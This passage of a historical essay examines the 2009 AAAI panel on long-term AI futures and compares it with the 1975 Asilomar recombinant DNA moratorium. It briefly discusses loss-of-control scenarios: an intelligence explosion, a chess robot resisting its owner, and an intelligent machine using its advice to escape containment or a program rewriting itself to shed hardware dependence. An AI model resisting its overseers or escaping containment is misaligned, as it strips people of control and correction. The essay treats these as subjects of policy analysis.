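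Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then work to increase it. Yudkowsky objected in his 2008 paper that a machine trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. Wiener's bottle factory example illustrates the same problem. The problem also makes Hibbard's law harder to enforce than Joy's ban, because inspectors would have to determine a machine's goals as well as find out whether it exists, which is already hard.

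## The 2009 panel: who met, what they were asked and what they concluded

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the president of AAAI, commissioned the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. By then, the people who warned most loudly about loss of control worked outside university AI departments. In an interview with John Markoff for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that AI researchers would "sooner or later" have to make some kind of statement, given how many technology enthusiasts and worried people were talking about intelligent machines. He compared the enthusiasts' ideas to the Christian belief in the Rapture.

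### The charge

The panel's charge, which Horvitz and Selman posted on AAAI's website, was to consider what AI research might succeed at and when, including the prospect that computers would match or surpass people in various ways. The panel was also to review and respond to concerns about loss of human control, and to consider the economic, legal and ethical effects of capable machines and what people could do in advance to improve the outcome. The charge cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity in connection with control, and Asimov's laws as an example of rules for autonomous systems.

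The last sentence of the panel's charge bears most directly on research limits. The panel would reflect on the value of "formulating guidelines for guiding research" and of policies that might "constrain or bias the behaviors" of autonomous systems. The guidelines could have included a moratorium, sealed laboratories or even the relinquishment Joy had proposed, while the policies would have covered how finished systems behave. AAAI had put both approaches on the agenda, whereas in 1972 Michie's group at Lake Como had largely refused to discuss limits on its own research.

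The wording was still cautious. The panel only had to consider whether guidelines would be valuable, not write any. It also had to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the future, a phrase that assumes some of the fears are myths but leaves open which ones.

### Who took part

The panel had three focus groups and twenty-five members, including its two chairs. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", the group that dealt with loss of control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", and David Waltz of Columbia University chaired "Ethical and Legal Challenges".

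The other twenty members were Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman.

Accounts of the panel's makeup differ. Campbell (2009), in the New Scientist article *Smart machines*, described a group of AI scientists, roboticists, and ethical and legal scholars. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, described its members in their interim report as computer scientists and leading AI researchers. The list of names fits the chairs' description better, although Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, is a clear exception. The group on ethics and law recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which suggests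 that the panel had few of them.

Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody had attended from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that make moral decisions. The two men had just published a book on the subject. Two of the panelists, Etzioni and Spears, had however written papers on making machines obey safety rules. A more serious gap was that the panel included none of the best-known people whose warnings it had to assess, such as Vinge, Joy, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Hibbard.

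Horvitz seems to have wanted a panel drawn mostly from within the field. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that he had intended "a largely field-internal reflection". There is a good case for this, since AI researchers knew better than anyone what their programs could and could not do. But they also had the most to lose from a limit on AI research, and without Omohundro or Yudkowsky, the group had to supply its own arguments for danger.

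### From phone calls to an interim report

Members began meeting by phone in mid-2008, according to Campbell, and then gathered at Asilomar. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* dates the gathering to 21–22 February 2009, while the New York Times gave 25 February. AAAI's dates are more likely to be right, because Campbell wrote that the panel met over a weekend, and 25 February was a Wednesday. The preface to *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project inspired by the panel, calls it a three-day meeting, perhaps counting the day people arrived.

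The caption to AAAI's group photograph names nineteen people. The six panel members it leaves out are Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone, who may have missed the meeting or only the photograph. Etzioni and Spears had both written safety papers inspired by Asimov, so if Etzioni was absent, Spears was the only one of the two at the meeting.

The panel first presented its findings on 15 July, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists a one-hour session with Horvitz and Selman as moderators and Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz as speakers. McAllester, whose group had dealt with loss of control, was not among the speakers. Markoff's article appeared on 25 July and Campbell's two days later. Horvitz and Selman published the interim report in August, so most people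 first learned of the panel from the press.

AAAI seems never to have issued a final report. Markoff had reported that one was due later in 2009, and the interim report described it as still to come. When Springer reprinted the interim report in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, Horvitz and Selman still wrote in the abstract that the final report "has not yet been issued". In 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence mentioned only "a short written report". In 2018 Grosz and Stone, who had both been on the panel, referred readers to AAAI's web page for the panel's findings. In 2026 that page still offered only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena.

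### Human-level machines and the intelligence explosion

Panel members told the Pasadena audience that they all thought human-level AI was possible in principle. Campbell described this as a system with expertise across a range of domains. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years away. Dietterich pointed out that much AI research was not aimed at such a system and instead produced what he called "idiot-savants", programs that are good at a narrow task such as mathematics.

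The unanimous answer is more informative than the dates. If everyone on the panel thought that a computer could in principle match a person, nobody was relying on an argument like Penrose's that this was impossible. Panelists who were not worried must have thought such machines were far off, or expected people to stay in charge of them.

The range of dates gives only the extremes. It would be the same if nearly everybody on the panel expected human-level AI within fifty years and one person said a thousand, or if nearly everybody said a thousand and one person said fifty. Michie's 1972 poll at least showed roughly how opinion divided. The interim report and the two press accounts give no comparable breakdown of the 2009 panel, so readers cannot tell from them whether opinion in the field had changed since 1972.

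Most members accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible in theory but doubted that one would happen in the foreseeable future. In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. They did not give dates for human-level AI or repeat the panel's unanimous view that it was possible.

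The panel still saw value in more research on ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish different kinds. This was a useful request because the term can cover both runaway growth of the kind Solomonoff described and decades of undramatic self-improvement, and someone who doubts the first may find the second ordinary.

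McAllester's group also reviewed work on rules for autonomous systems, some of which the chairs compared to Asimov's laws. Horvitz later wrote that much work remained in theorem proving, decision theory and program verification, and that advances would be relevant to concerns about loss of control. The panel could therefore make a definite recommendation on behavioural constraints.

The interim report neither recommends limiting research nor argues against it. It also drops the word "Guidelines" from the name that McAllester's group had in the charge. Grosz and Stone later summarised the charge as covering policies and guidelines "needed for autonomous systems", without mentioning guidelines for research. These changes may have been only for brevity. The published findings do not show that the panel reached any verdict on research limits, so they do not support the conclusion that it examined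 and rejected them.

### Criminals, privacy and who is at the controls

The panel worried more about what people might do with AI. Tambe's group, which covered what the interim report calls "shorter-term challenges", considered malicious software that could learn and reason. Campbell described a virus that an identity thief plants on a smartphone. It silently monitors the owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little or no guidance from the thief. Campbell wrote that most researchers thought they could develop such a virus. "If we could do it, they could," said Mitchell, who taught at Carnegie Mellon University, referring to organised crime.

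Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack, but reported a shared view that people should invest in security, cryptography and intrusion detection before there was evidence of one. The panel was thus willing to act before a danger appeared, yet it did not suggest similar urgency about loss of control. A reasonable explanation, based on Mitchell's remark, is that the researchers could already see how to build the virus, whereas nobody could see how to build a superhuman machine. That justifies doing more about criminals in 2009, but it does not show that loss of control is unlikely in the long run.

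Some of the panel's shorter-term proposals were also about control, on a smaller scale. The panel wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and smoother transitions between automatic and human control. Horvitz later gave China Airlines flight 006 as an example of a bad transition. The jumbo jet went into a steep dive in 1985 when its captain took over from the autopilot. He was able to switch the autopilot off but did not understand what it had been doing, a situation Wiener had worried about.

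Waltz's group asked who should pay when an autonomous system does costly damage that nobody foresaw. It also discussed machines that make or advise on grave decisions, such as medical treatment or the choice of military targets, and machines that seem to care about people but feel nothing. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a system of the last kind, which asked patients about their symptoms. The New York Times reported that when a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen answered, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A doctor later told Horvitz that this was a great idea, because he had no time for that himself.

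Privacy was also prominent. Mitchell told Markoff that he had gone into the meeting thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had made him want to be more outspoken. His example was the vast amount of data that organisations collect about people's lives, so his change of mind is weak evidence that the meeting made anyone more worried about superhuman machines.

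### Were they debating limits on research?

Markoff opened his article by reporting that computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, were debating "limits on research that might lead to loss of human control". Further down, he wrote that Horvitz and his colleagues were looking for ways to guide research away from catastrophe, and that "some research might, for instance, be conducted in a high-security laboratory". The section below compares the panel's charge, Markoff's and Campbell's press accounts, and the interim report.

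| Subject | Charge | Press, July 2009 | Interim report, August 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on research | Consider the value of guidelines | Scientists are debating limits; a high-security laboratory is one possibility | No recommendation |
| Constraints on machines | Consider policies for autonomous systems | No mention | Review of Asimov-like rules; more research on verification |
| Human-level AI | Consider whether and when | Possible in principle, in 20 to 1,000 years | No estimate |
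| Intelligence explosion | Review and respond to concerns | Possible in theory; most members doubt it for the foreseeable future | Overall scepticism; better definitions |
| Jobs | Consider economic effects | Machines may destroy a widening range of jobs | No mention |
| Criminal use | No mention | A major worry | Research on defences in advance |

Markoff was at least right about the agenda, since the panel's charge covered guidelines for research. Somebody probably did mention laboratories, but it is not clear who. Markoff's sentence about them follows one about Horvitz's views but is not in quotation marks, so the example could be Horvitz's or Markoff's own. A high-security laboratory would have been a form of containment, so Vinge's objection to confining an intelligent machine would have applied to it. Neither the interim report nor Campbell's article indicates that the panel worked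 through that objection or even considered the laboratory seriously.

Markoff's description of the panel's mood is harder to accept. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a later talk, Selman recalled a general sentiment that developments in the field needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". Panellists felt that the warnings about risk came from outside AI and were too alarmist. Markoff himself reported that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously on the internet. They seem to have been alarmed by more immediate dangers, such as criminals with clever software, robots able to kill without human orders, and computer worms that nobody could eradicate. They said that these worms had reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence.

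Readers could also underestimate what the panel had attempted. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009), a blog post written on the day of Markoff's article, described the panel as having looked at near-term issues instead of superhuman AI, and said it did not sound terribly interesting. Two weeks later the blogger found the panel's charge on AAAI's home page, judged it more ambitious than the article had suggested, and was impressed. The charge described what the panel had set out to do, but the panel's conclusions on superhuman AI took up only a few paragraphs of the interim report.

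### The missing rationale

McAllester's group suggested that AI researchers tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists". Horvitz and Selman did not set out that rationale in the interim report, so readers have to piece one together from scattered remarks.

One remark is that AI researchers themselves found the field's progress "somewhat disappointing", and another, in Campbell's account, is that no project at the time could lead to self-improving systems. Dietterich's point about narrow programs supports both. These are good reasons to think that an intelligence explosion was not about to happen in 2009. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen once somebody built a human-level machine, which at least one panellist thought possible within about twenty years. By Good's argument, such a machine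 could soon help to design better ones. A sceptic therefore needs some reason to think that this process would stay slow, or that people would stay in control if it did not. The panel did not publish a reason of either kind, though one may well exist.

The scepticism about large-scale loss of control needed separate support, because control could be lost without an intelligence explosion. Michie had feared networks too complex for anyone to understand, and Horvitz told Campbell that researchers were close to creating systems so complex and opaque "that we don't understand them". Omohundro's chess robot could resist its owner without becoming much cleverer. In the interim report the chairs named Kurzweil as the main source of utopian hopes, but traced fears of disaster to popular novels and films. They did not discuss Omohundro's argument, which he had published the year before. Selman recalled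 that the warnings came from outside AI. That was where they were coming from in 2009, but it would not have been a reason to doubt them, and it fits the history poorly, since Michie and Solomonoff had both worked in the field.

Even a sound case for "low likelihood" would not have been enough to justify comfort. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI this century, a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion follows, and a 30 per cent chance that people then lose control for good. The numbers are invented, and the combined chance is

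0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03

or 3 per cent. That is a low likelihood in ordinary speech, but few people would find it comforting if the whole of society were at stake. Someone who put each step at 5 per cent would get about one in eight thousand and might reasonably stop worrying. Both people could have signed the panel's sentence about low likelihood.

The order of the recommendations is also odd. Some panellists wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and estimate how likely the different kinds were, but McAllester's group wanted to tell the public straight away that such outcomes were unlikely. If the definitions were still too loose for a good estimate of the likelihood, the public should at least have been told so.

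In the panel's defence, the interim report was a short summary, and its authors expected a longer one to follow. People who predict something that has never happened also carry much of the burden of proof, and in 2009 they could not point to a machine that was close to improving itself. Asking for research on verification and definitions was sensible given what was known. It matters more that the panel never published a final report than that the interim one was short, because the missing rationale presumably belonged in the final report.

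In the 2014 memo that launched the Stanford study, Horvitz gave one reason for wanting to reassure people. He listed, among the topics to investigate, how anxiety about loss of control might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". He also wrote that delays in applying existing AI, in hospitals for example, were already causing deaths, and that such missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. This comes close to an argument against research limits. It is strong against a general ban on AI but much weaker against a limit on machines that redesign themselves, since hospitals can use existing programs without such machines.

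### Dissent within the panel

A correspondent later asked McAllester by e-mail whether anyone had made progress in sharing the rationale. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades should not be dismissed. He added that he was trying his very hardest to make it happen. This is a strange position for the chair of the group whose report suggested reassuring the public. It also weakens the argument from the lack of projects, though perhaps not by much, since his ambition does not show that he was close to success.

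Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the panellists, had described McAllester's view in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009), on 31 July, before the interim report came out. McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Then a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same again. He thought the singularity could come in the next couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people think in ways computers never can.

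McAllester also placed the explosion earlier in AI's development than Good had. He thought computers would need it before they could do everything people can do. If he was right, the panel's widely scattered estimates for human-level AI could not be relied on to predict when the explosion might begin, because a machine still well below human level at most things could start it.

The chairs' phrase "overall skepticism" was not false, since it allows for some dissenters. But readers of the interim report could not learn from it that the chair of the group on control was one of the dissenters.

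Horvitz was also less settled than the interim report suggests. He told an interviewer that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to turn into a Boeing 747 on its own. Asked whether he thought the singularity was ridiculous, he said no. There had been "a mix of views", and he had "mixed feelings" himself. His comparison counts against the idea that a simple program might suddenly become something else, but it is less useful as a guide to how long the change would take. The Wright brothers tested their ideas for steering an aircraft on a kite in 1899, and the first 747 flew seventy years later. People did all the design work in between, and the disputed question is what happens when machines start to do it.

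### Critics from 2010 to 2012

Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that the law should govern what superintelligent machines value, attacked the panel's call for public reassurance. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) grouped the interim report with statements by Kurzweil and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer. He argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born, because the human mind has a physical basis and technology can in time do anything that is physically possible. The panel had agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, so Hibbard's real disagreement with it was about timing, and his argument from physics does not show how soon such machines will exist.

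He granted that people might not have to fear losing control of machines. He thought the danger was that intelligent machines would serve their owners. A dictator could rely on an army of robots that nobody could defeat. Rich people could buy larger artificial minds and use them to get even richer, until class mobility became impossible and the most intelligent spoke languages that ordinary people could not learn. He wanted regulations, treaties and a public debate. None of these harms requires a machine to disobey anyone, so his objection would have applied even if the panel had fully explained why it was comfortable about control.

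Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, focused on the pace of progress in his comment, published with the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's report. He thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that one might still come in the not so distant future. He expected the most promising ideas to come from neuroscience, such as deep machine learning, which uses layers of processing that resemble part of the brain. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible, then ask how long people would have before they could no longer control the machines' development, and whether anyone could enforce policies to keep the technology from adversaries. He wrote that simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

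Arel gave no probability or date for the breakthrough, so his forecast is no easier to check than the panel's. But his objection doesn't depend on the forecast. A field can go decades without a breakthrough and then have one, so researchers can infer little from slow past progress about how much warning they would get. His question about enforcement also resembles the one about research guidelines that the panel left unanswered.

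Vinge's comment on the same reprint was much gentler than his 1993 essay would suggest. He listed points on which he especially agreed with the panel and did not mention its scepticism about the singularity. He thought that better collaboration between people and computers, along with continued discussion, was the most important way to ensure a good outcome. He said that discussion of the singularity, unlike that of problems such as climate change, is only partly about avoiding disaster, and he expected more and more people to join the work, "mostly for happy reasons". He also agreed that explicit AI research was just one part of a much larger effort, driven by demand from almost everywhere for better computing, communication and automation. If so, a limit that applied only to AI laboratories would not affect most of that work.

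## Why the biologists' moratorium of the 1970s was not copied

AAAI held its 2009 meeting at Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments that they had voluntarily halted. The experiments had caused no known harm. The biologists replaced their moratorium with a containment system that let most of the work continue. The AI panel proposed neither a moratorium nor a containment system, and the details of the biologists' system help explain why.

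### One experiment, from halt to permission

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals and can also infect people. In the early 1970s his laboratory joined the virus's DNA to genes from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected before Berg published the technique in 1972, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Pollack feared the tumour genes might get into cultures of *E. coli* and put laboratory workers at risk. Berg put off further work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

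The danger was uncertain even for SV40. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, so doctors in the mid-1950s unknowingly gave it to millions of people. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, reported no sign that it had made any of them ill.

Berg's refusal did not stop anyone else. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* an antibiotic-resistance gene on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that a bacterium copies along with its own. Other scientists asked for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled that he was "really shocked".

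Berg was by then chairing a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and in July 1974 its members published a letter. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
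- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

They also asked colleagues to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments would be held back.

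Berg later objected to the name "moratorium letter" because many experiments could go ahead, as he explained in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*. But an agreed halt to a few kinds of experiment is still a moratorium, and this one was unusually successful. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004), he wrote that everyone observed it, although many scientists disliked it. They probably complied partly because it covered so little and a meeting to reconsider it was only months away.

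About 150 people came to that meeting, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, scientists wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work, and at the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. The participants also wanted biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm.

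In June 1976 NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, with four grades of laboratory (P1 to P4) and three grades of biological barrier. The rules for Berg's kind of experiment changed as follows:

| Date | Rule for joining SV40 DNA to a plasmid and growing it in *E. coli* |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Defer it |
| February 1975 | Allowed in a moderate-risk laboratory, with bacteria and plasmids shown to grow poorly outside it |
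| June 1976 | Allowed in a P4 laboratory with specially weakened bacteria, or in a P3 laboratory if the bacteria have also passed tests in animals |
| June 1976, after the scientist has isolated the DNA and shown that it contains no harmful genes | Allowed in a P3 laboratory with specially weakened bacteria |

Only about one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, but a millilitre of dense culture can hold a billion bacteria. A spill of that size would leave about ten survivors, and a spill of ten litres about 100,000. The guidelines therefore always required a physical barrier too. By January 1977 nobody had submitted any bacteria for the animal-tested grade, so scientists could start the SV40 experiment only in one of the few P4 laboratories.

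Some experiments remained banned. The 1975 participants had ruled out splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs, splicing toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of anything that could make a harmful product. NIH added others, such as making a plant disease more virulent and releasing any modified organism into the environment. The ban covered tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated moderate risk, but not SV40, which the institute rated low risk.

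### Money as the means of enforcement

NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of their experiment and say how they would contain them. The scientists who reviewed the application then checked that judgment. Other government funders, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon adopted the same rules.

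Private companies were free to ignore the NIH guidelines. Talbot writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and that none reached the floor of either house. Some towns acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all work at the P3 and P4 containment levels at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the question. The board, which included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. It recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

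NIH soon loosened its rules on recombinant DNA research. At a workshop in 1977, experts agreed that foreign DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into a dangerous germ. NIH lowered most of the containment levels in December 1978 and then revised the guidelines about every three months. When *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) was published, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them. Scientists had done millions of these experiments without a documented hazard to public health.

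This record suggests that ordinary gene splicing was safe all along. It is weaker evidence about the experiments that the rules banned or restricted to labs with air locks, because few people could find out what those would do.

### How far AI met the same conditions

A biologist in 1974 could tell whether the moratorium covered an experiment from the source of the DNA, what carried it and which organism received it. This worked even when nobody knew what the DNA would do. In a "shotgun" experiment, a scientist cuts up all of an animal's DNA and inserts the fragments without knowing which genes they contain. NIH graded these experiments by how dangerous the animal's DNA was likely to be to people. Primate DNA needed the strictest containment, followed by DNA from other mammals and birds, and then DNA from cold-blooded animals such as frogs.

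AI researchers could also have used rough indicators, such as how much computing power a program needed or whether it could change itself. But the biologists could draw on long experience with diseases, which the US Public Health Service had already ranked from 1 to 5 by hazard. Nobody had a comparable list of machines that had escaped control, so AI researchers had little basis for choosing an indicator.

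The hazard was also more immediate in 1974. Scientists had already asked for the plasmids, and they had a selfish reason to wait because they would be the first to fall ill if something went wrong. Neither field had proof of danger, but the biologists had a plausible account of each step. A bacterium that can live in the gut could acquire a tumour gene, a laboratory worker could swallow it, and the gene could spread to other bacteria. In AI, Omohundro had described why a chess robot might resist its owner, but nobody in 2009 was about to build such a robot.

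Containment suits bacteria better than software. A weakened germ tends to die out after it escapes. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) gives the example of a new organism that starts as 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival. It falls to one in a million after about 200 generations, or eight to nine days if a generation lasts an hour. An escaped program runs as well on any other suitable computer as on its original one. Programmers could make it depend on special hardware, much as Merkle's nanotechnology devices would have depended on a central computer, but a program able to rewrite itself might remove that dependence.

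Containment also interfered less with the biologists' work. Berg could study a viral gene and publish what he learned while the bacteria stayed in the laboratory. People would want an intelligent machine largely for its advice, and Vinge had argued that it would use that advice to escape.

Few laboratories were splicing genes in 1974, and some of them relied on colleagues for plasmids, so the suppliers learned what others were planning. By 1983 thousands of laboratories were doing it, but by then the rules were in place and scientists knew more about the risks. AI work was no longer confined to a few laboratories when the panel met. Horvitz and Selman noted that advanced methods were becoming available as toolkits to developers well outside the research community.

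AI in 2009 also had no equivalent of NIH. Much of the work took place in companies such as Microsoft, Horvitz's employer, which did not need grants. The biologists' system did not cover companies either, but companies did little of the research in the 1970s. AI might have come closer to having such a funder in that decade, when the Pentagon paid for work such as speech recognition. But the Pentagon wanted the results for military use, whereas NIH existed to protect health and had good reason to discourage the creation of new diseases.

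The biologists also had a way to end their moratorium. They could test whether weakened bacteria survived, feed the bacteria to animals, and relax the rules if nothing happened. A reassuring test for an intelligence explosion is much harder to design. In Solomonoff's kind of model, runaway growth looks almost the same as ordinary growth at first, so researchers would learn little about a large self-improving program from a small one that behaved well. A moratorium on AI research might therefore have gone on indefinitely, or ended without anyone knowing whether that was safe.

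### The reasons Horvitz and Selman gave

The two chairs wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", though they also had the biologists in mind. They shared the biologists' goal of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975, but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". In 1975 biologists were under a moratorium and urgently had to deal with a sudden new ability to modify genes, whereas AI had no moratorium and had advanced only gradually.

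The AI meeting was less urgent because no moratorium was in place, but this does not explain why the panel did not propose one, since biologists had none either until Berg's committee asked for it. Slow progress in AI is a better explanation, because it gave researchers time to wait for a clearer danger. However, the same interim report describes AI applications reaching the market faster and people relying more on automation. If AI was spreading while the science moved slowly, a limit would become harder to enforce while researchers waited for the danger to become easier to define.

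Selman returned to the comparison in 2015, when he thought progress was accelerating dramatically. By then, more AI researchers expected human-level machines, but they did not agree on what to do. In his slides, Selman contrasted their position with that of the biologists, who faced immediate risks and could reduce them considerably by physical means. He thought AI researchers might agree on a ban on autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the techniques behind such drones would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and driverless cars and trading systems needed autonomy.

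Throughout the moratorium, the biologists went on using their basic techniques of cutting and joining DNA and avoided only certain combinations. A ban on lethal drones would similarly forbid combining face recognition, autonomy and weapons, but it would be easier to evade. A biologist in 1974 needed the right virus and plasmid and the skill to join them, while an engineer with a drone, a weapon and ordinary software would already have most of what the ban was meant to prevent. A drone ban would also do nothing about a superhuman machine that had no weapon attached. Selman preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable constraints on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors a running system.

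### Berg's warning

When The New York Times asked Berg about the AI meeting in 2009, he said that scientists should engage the public before alarm and opposition become unshakable. He gave genetically modified food as an example of waiting too long, where the sides had become entrenched and people "talk right past each other".

He had explained five years earlier why he thought the 1975 approach would fail in most modern disputes. The scientists doing the work had raised the alarm themselves, though this set back their own research somewhat, and they had settled the matter before a lasting opposition formed. Later controversies, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, involved commercial interests and religious and ethical conflicts that no meeting of experts could resolve. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, mentions company representatives among those present in 1975, but there was not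 yet an industry with products to defend.

By Berg's criteria, the AI panel was in a poor position to win the public's trust. He thought the biologists had won it by drawing attention to the risks of their own experiments. In AI, the best-known warnings came from outside the field, and the panel's members wanted to reassure people that radical outcomes were unlikely. Berg also valued having reporters at the biologists' meeting, where they made up more than a tenth of the participants and could describe the quarrels as well as the conclusions, whereas the AI panel met in private.

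Berg's advice to act early is hard to combine with the biologists' method, which requires a danger specific enough to produce a list of experiments to defer. In genetics, the danger became specific while the opposing interests were still weak. AI may never have had such a period, because companies were selling it long before anyone could make such a list.

### Scientists making their own rules

Critics in the 1970s objected that scientists had taken the lead on a matter that concerned everyone. Berg replied that the debate had kept the public informed and produced wide support for a measured approach. He also acknowledged that the participants had a stake in letting the science move forward and in not leaving the rules to others.

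There is some evidence that this stake affected the result. When NIH (1976) announced the guidelines, it said that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions. The agency had received many letters criticizing an earlier draft, most of them because the draft was too lax. It later widened its advisory committee, which had begun with 14 members, all of them scientists. From 1978 the committee had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. So what people remember as self-regulation depended on a government agency that made the rules stricter, brought in outsiders and controlled the funding.

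In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, Hurlbut (2025) argued that the meeting's legacy is its approach to self-regulation, not its specific rules. The approach has certainly spread further than the rules. According to a commentary reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, people debating AI, autonomous weapons, gene editing and geoengineering have all cited Asilomar as a useful model. But without a funder like NIH, an AI version would have had to rely on researchers and companies choosing to comply.

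The other common criticism is that the biologists left out ethics, law and biological warfare. Berg and Singer answered that this was deliberate, because time was short and such applications were still speculative, while the risk to health was pressing. That is a good reason for postponing discussion of human gene therapy, which was years away, but it is less convincing for weapons, because governments had already built biological weapons without gene splicing. The 1975 recommendations also protected people only from accidents, since an air lock does not stop someone who wants to release a germ. The AI panel worried more about criminals than about accidents of this kind, so even an exact copy of the biologists' system would not have addressed the danger the panel took most seriously.

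## What the debate changed after 2009

After the 2009 panel, Horvitz thought many of its questions were too big to settle in one sitting. Early in 2014 he asked Stanford University to host a study that would revisit them over a hundred years, and Stanford agreed that June. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is the panel's best-documented effect. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) wrote that the value of the Asilomar discussions had "sparked" the study, and AI100's website gives the same history.

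The panel is much harder to connect with the calls in the 2020s to halt or slow AI research. Those calls resemble older ideas, such as the biologists' moratorium and Joy's relinquishment, but the resemblance does not show that they came from those ideas.

### Three reports from Stanford

A standing committee runs AI100 and recruits a new panel every five years to write a report. Several members of the 2009 panel took leading roles in the project. Grosz chaired the first committee, Stone led the first report, and Sheila McIlraith chaired the committee in 2026.

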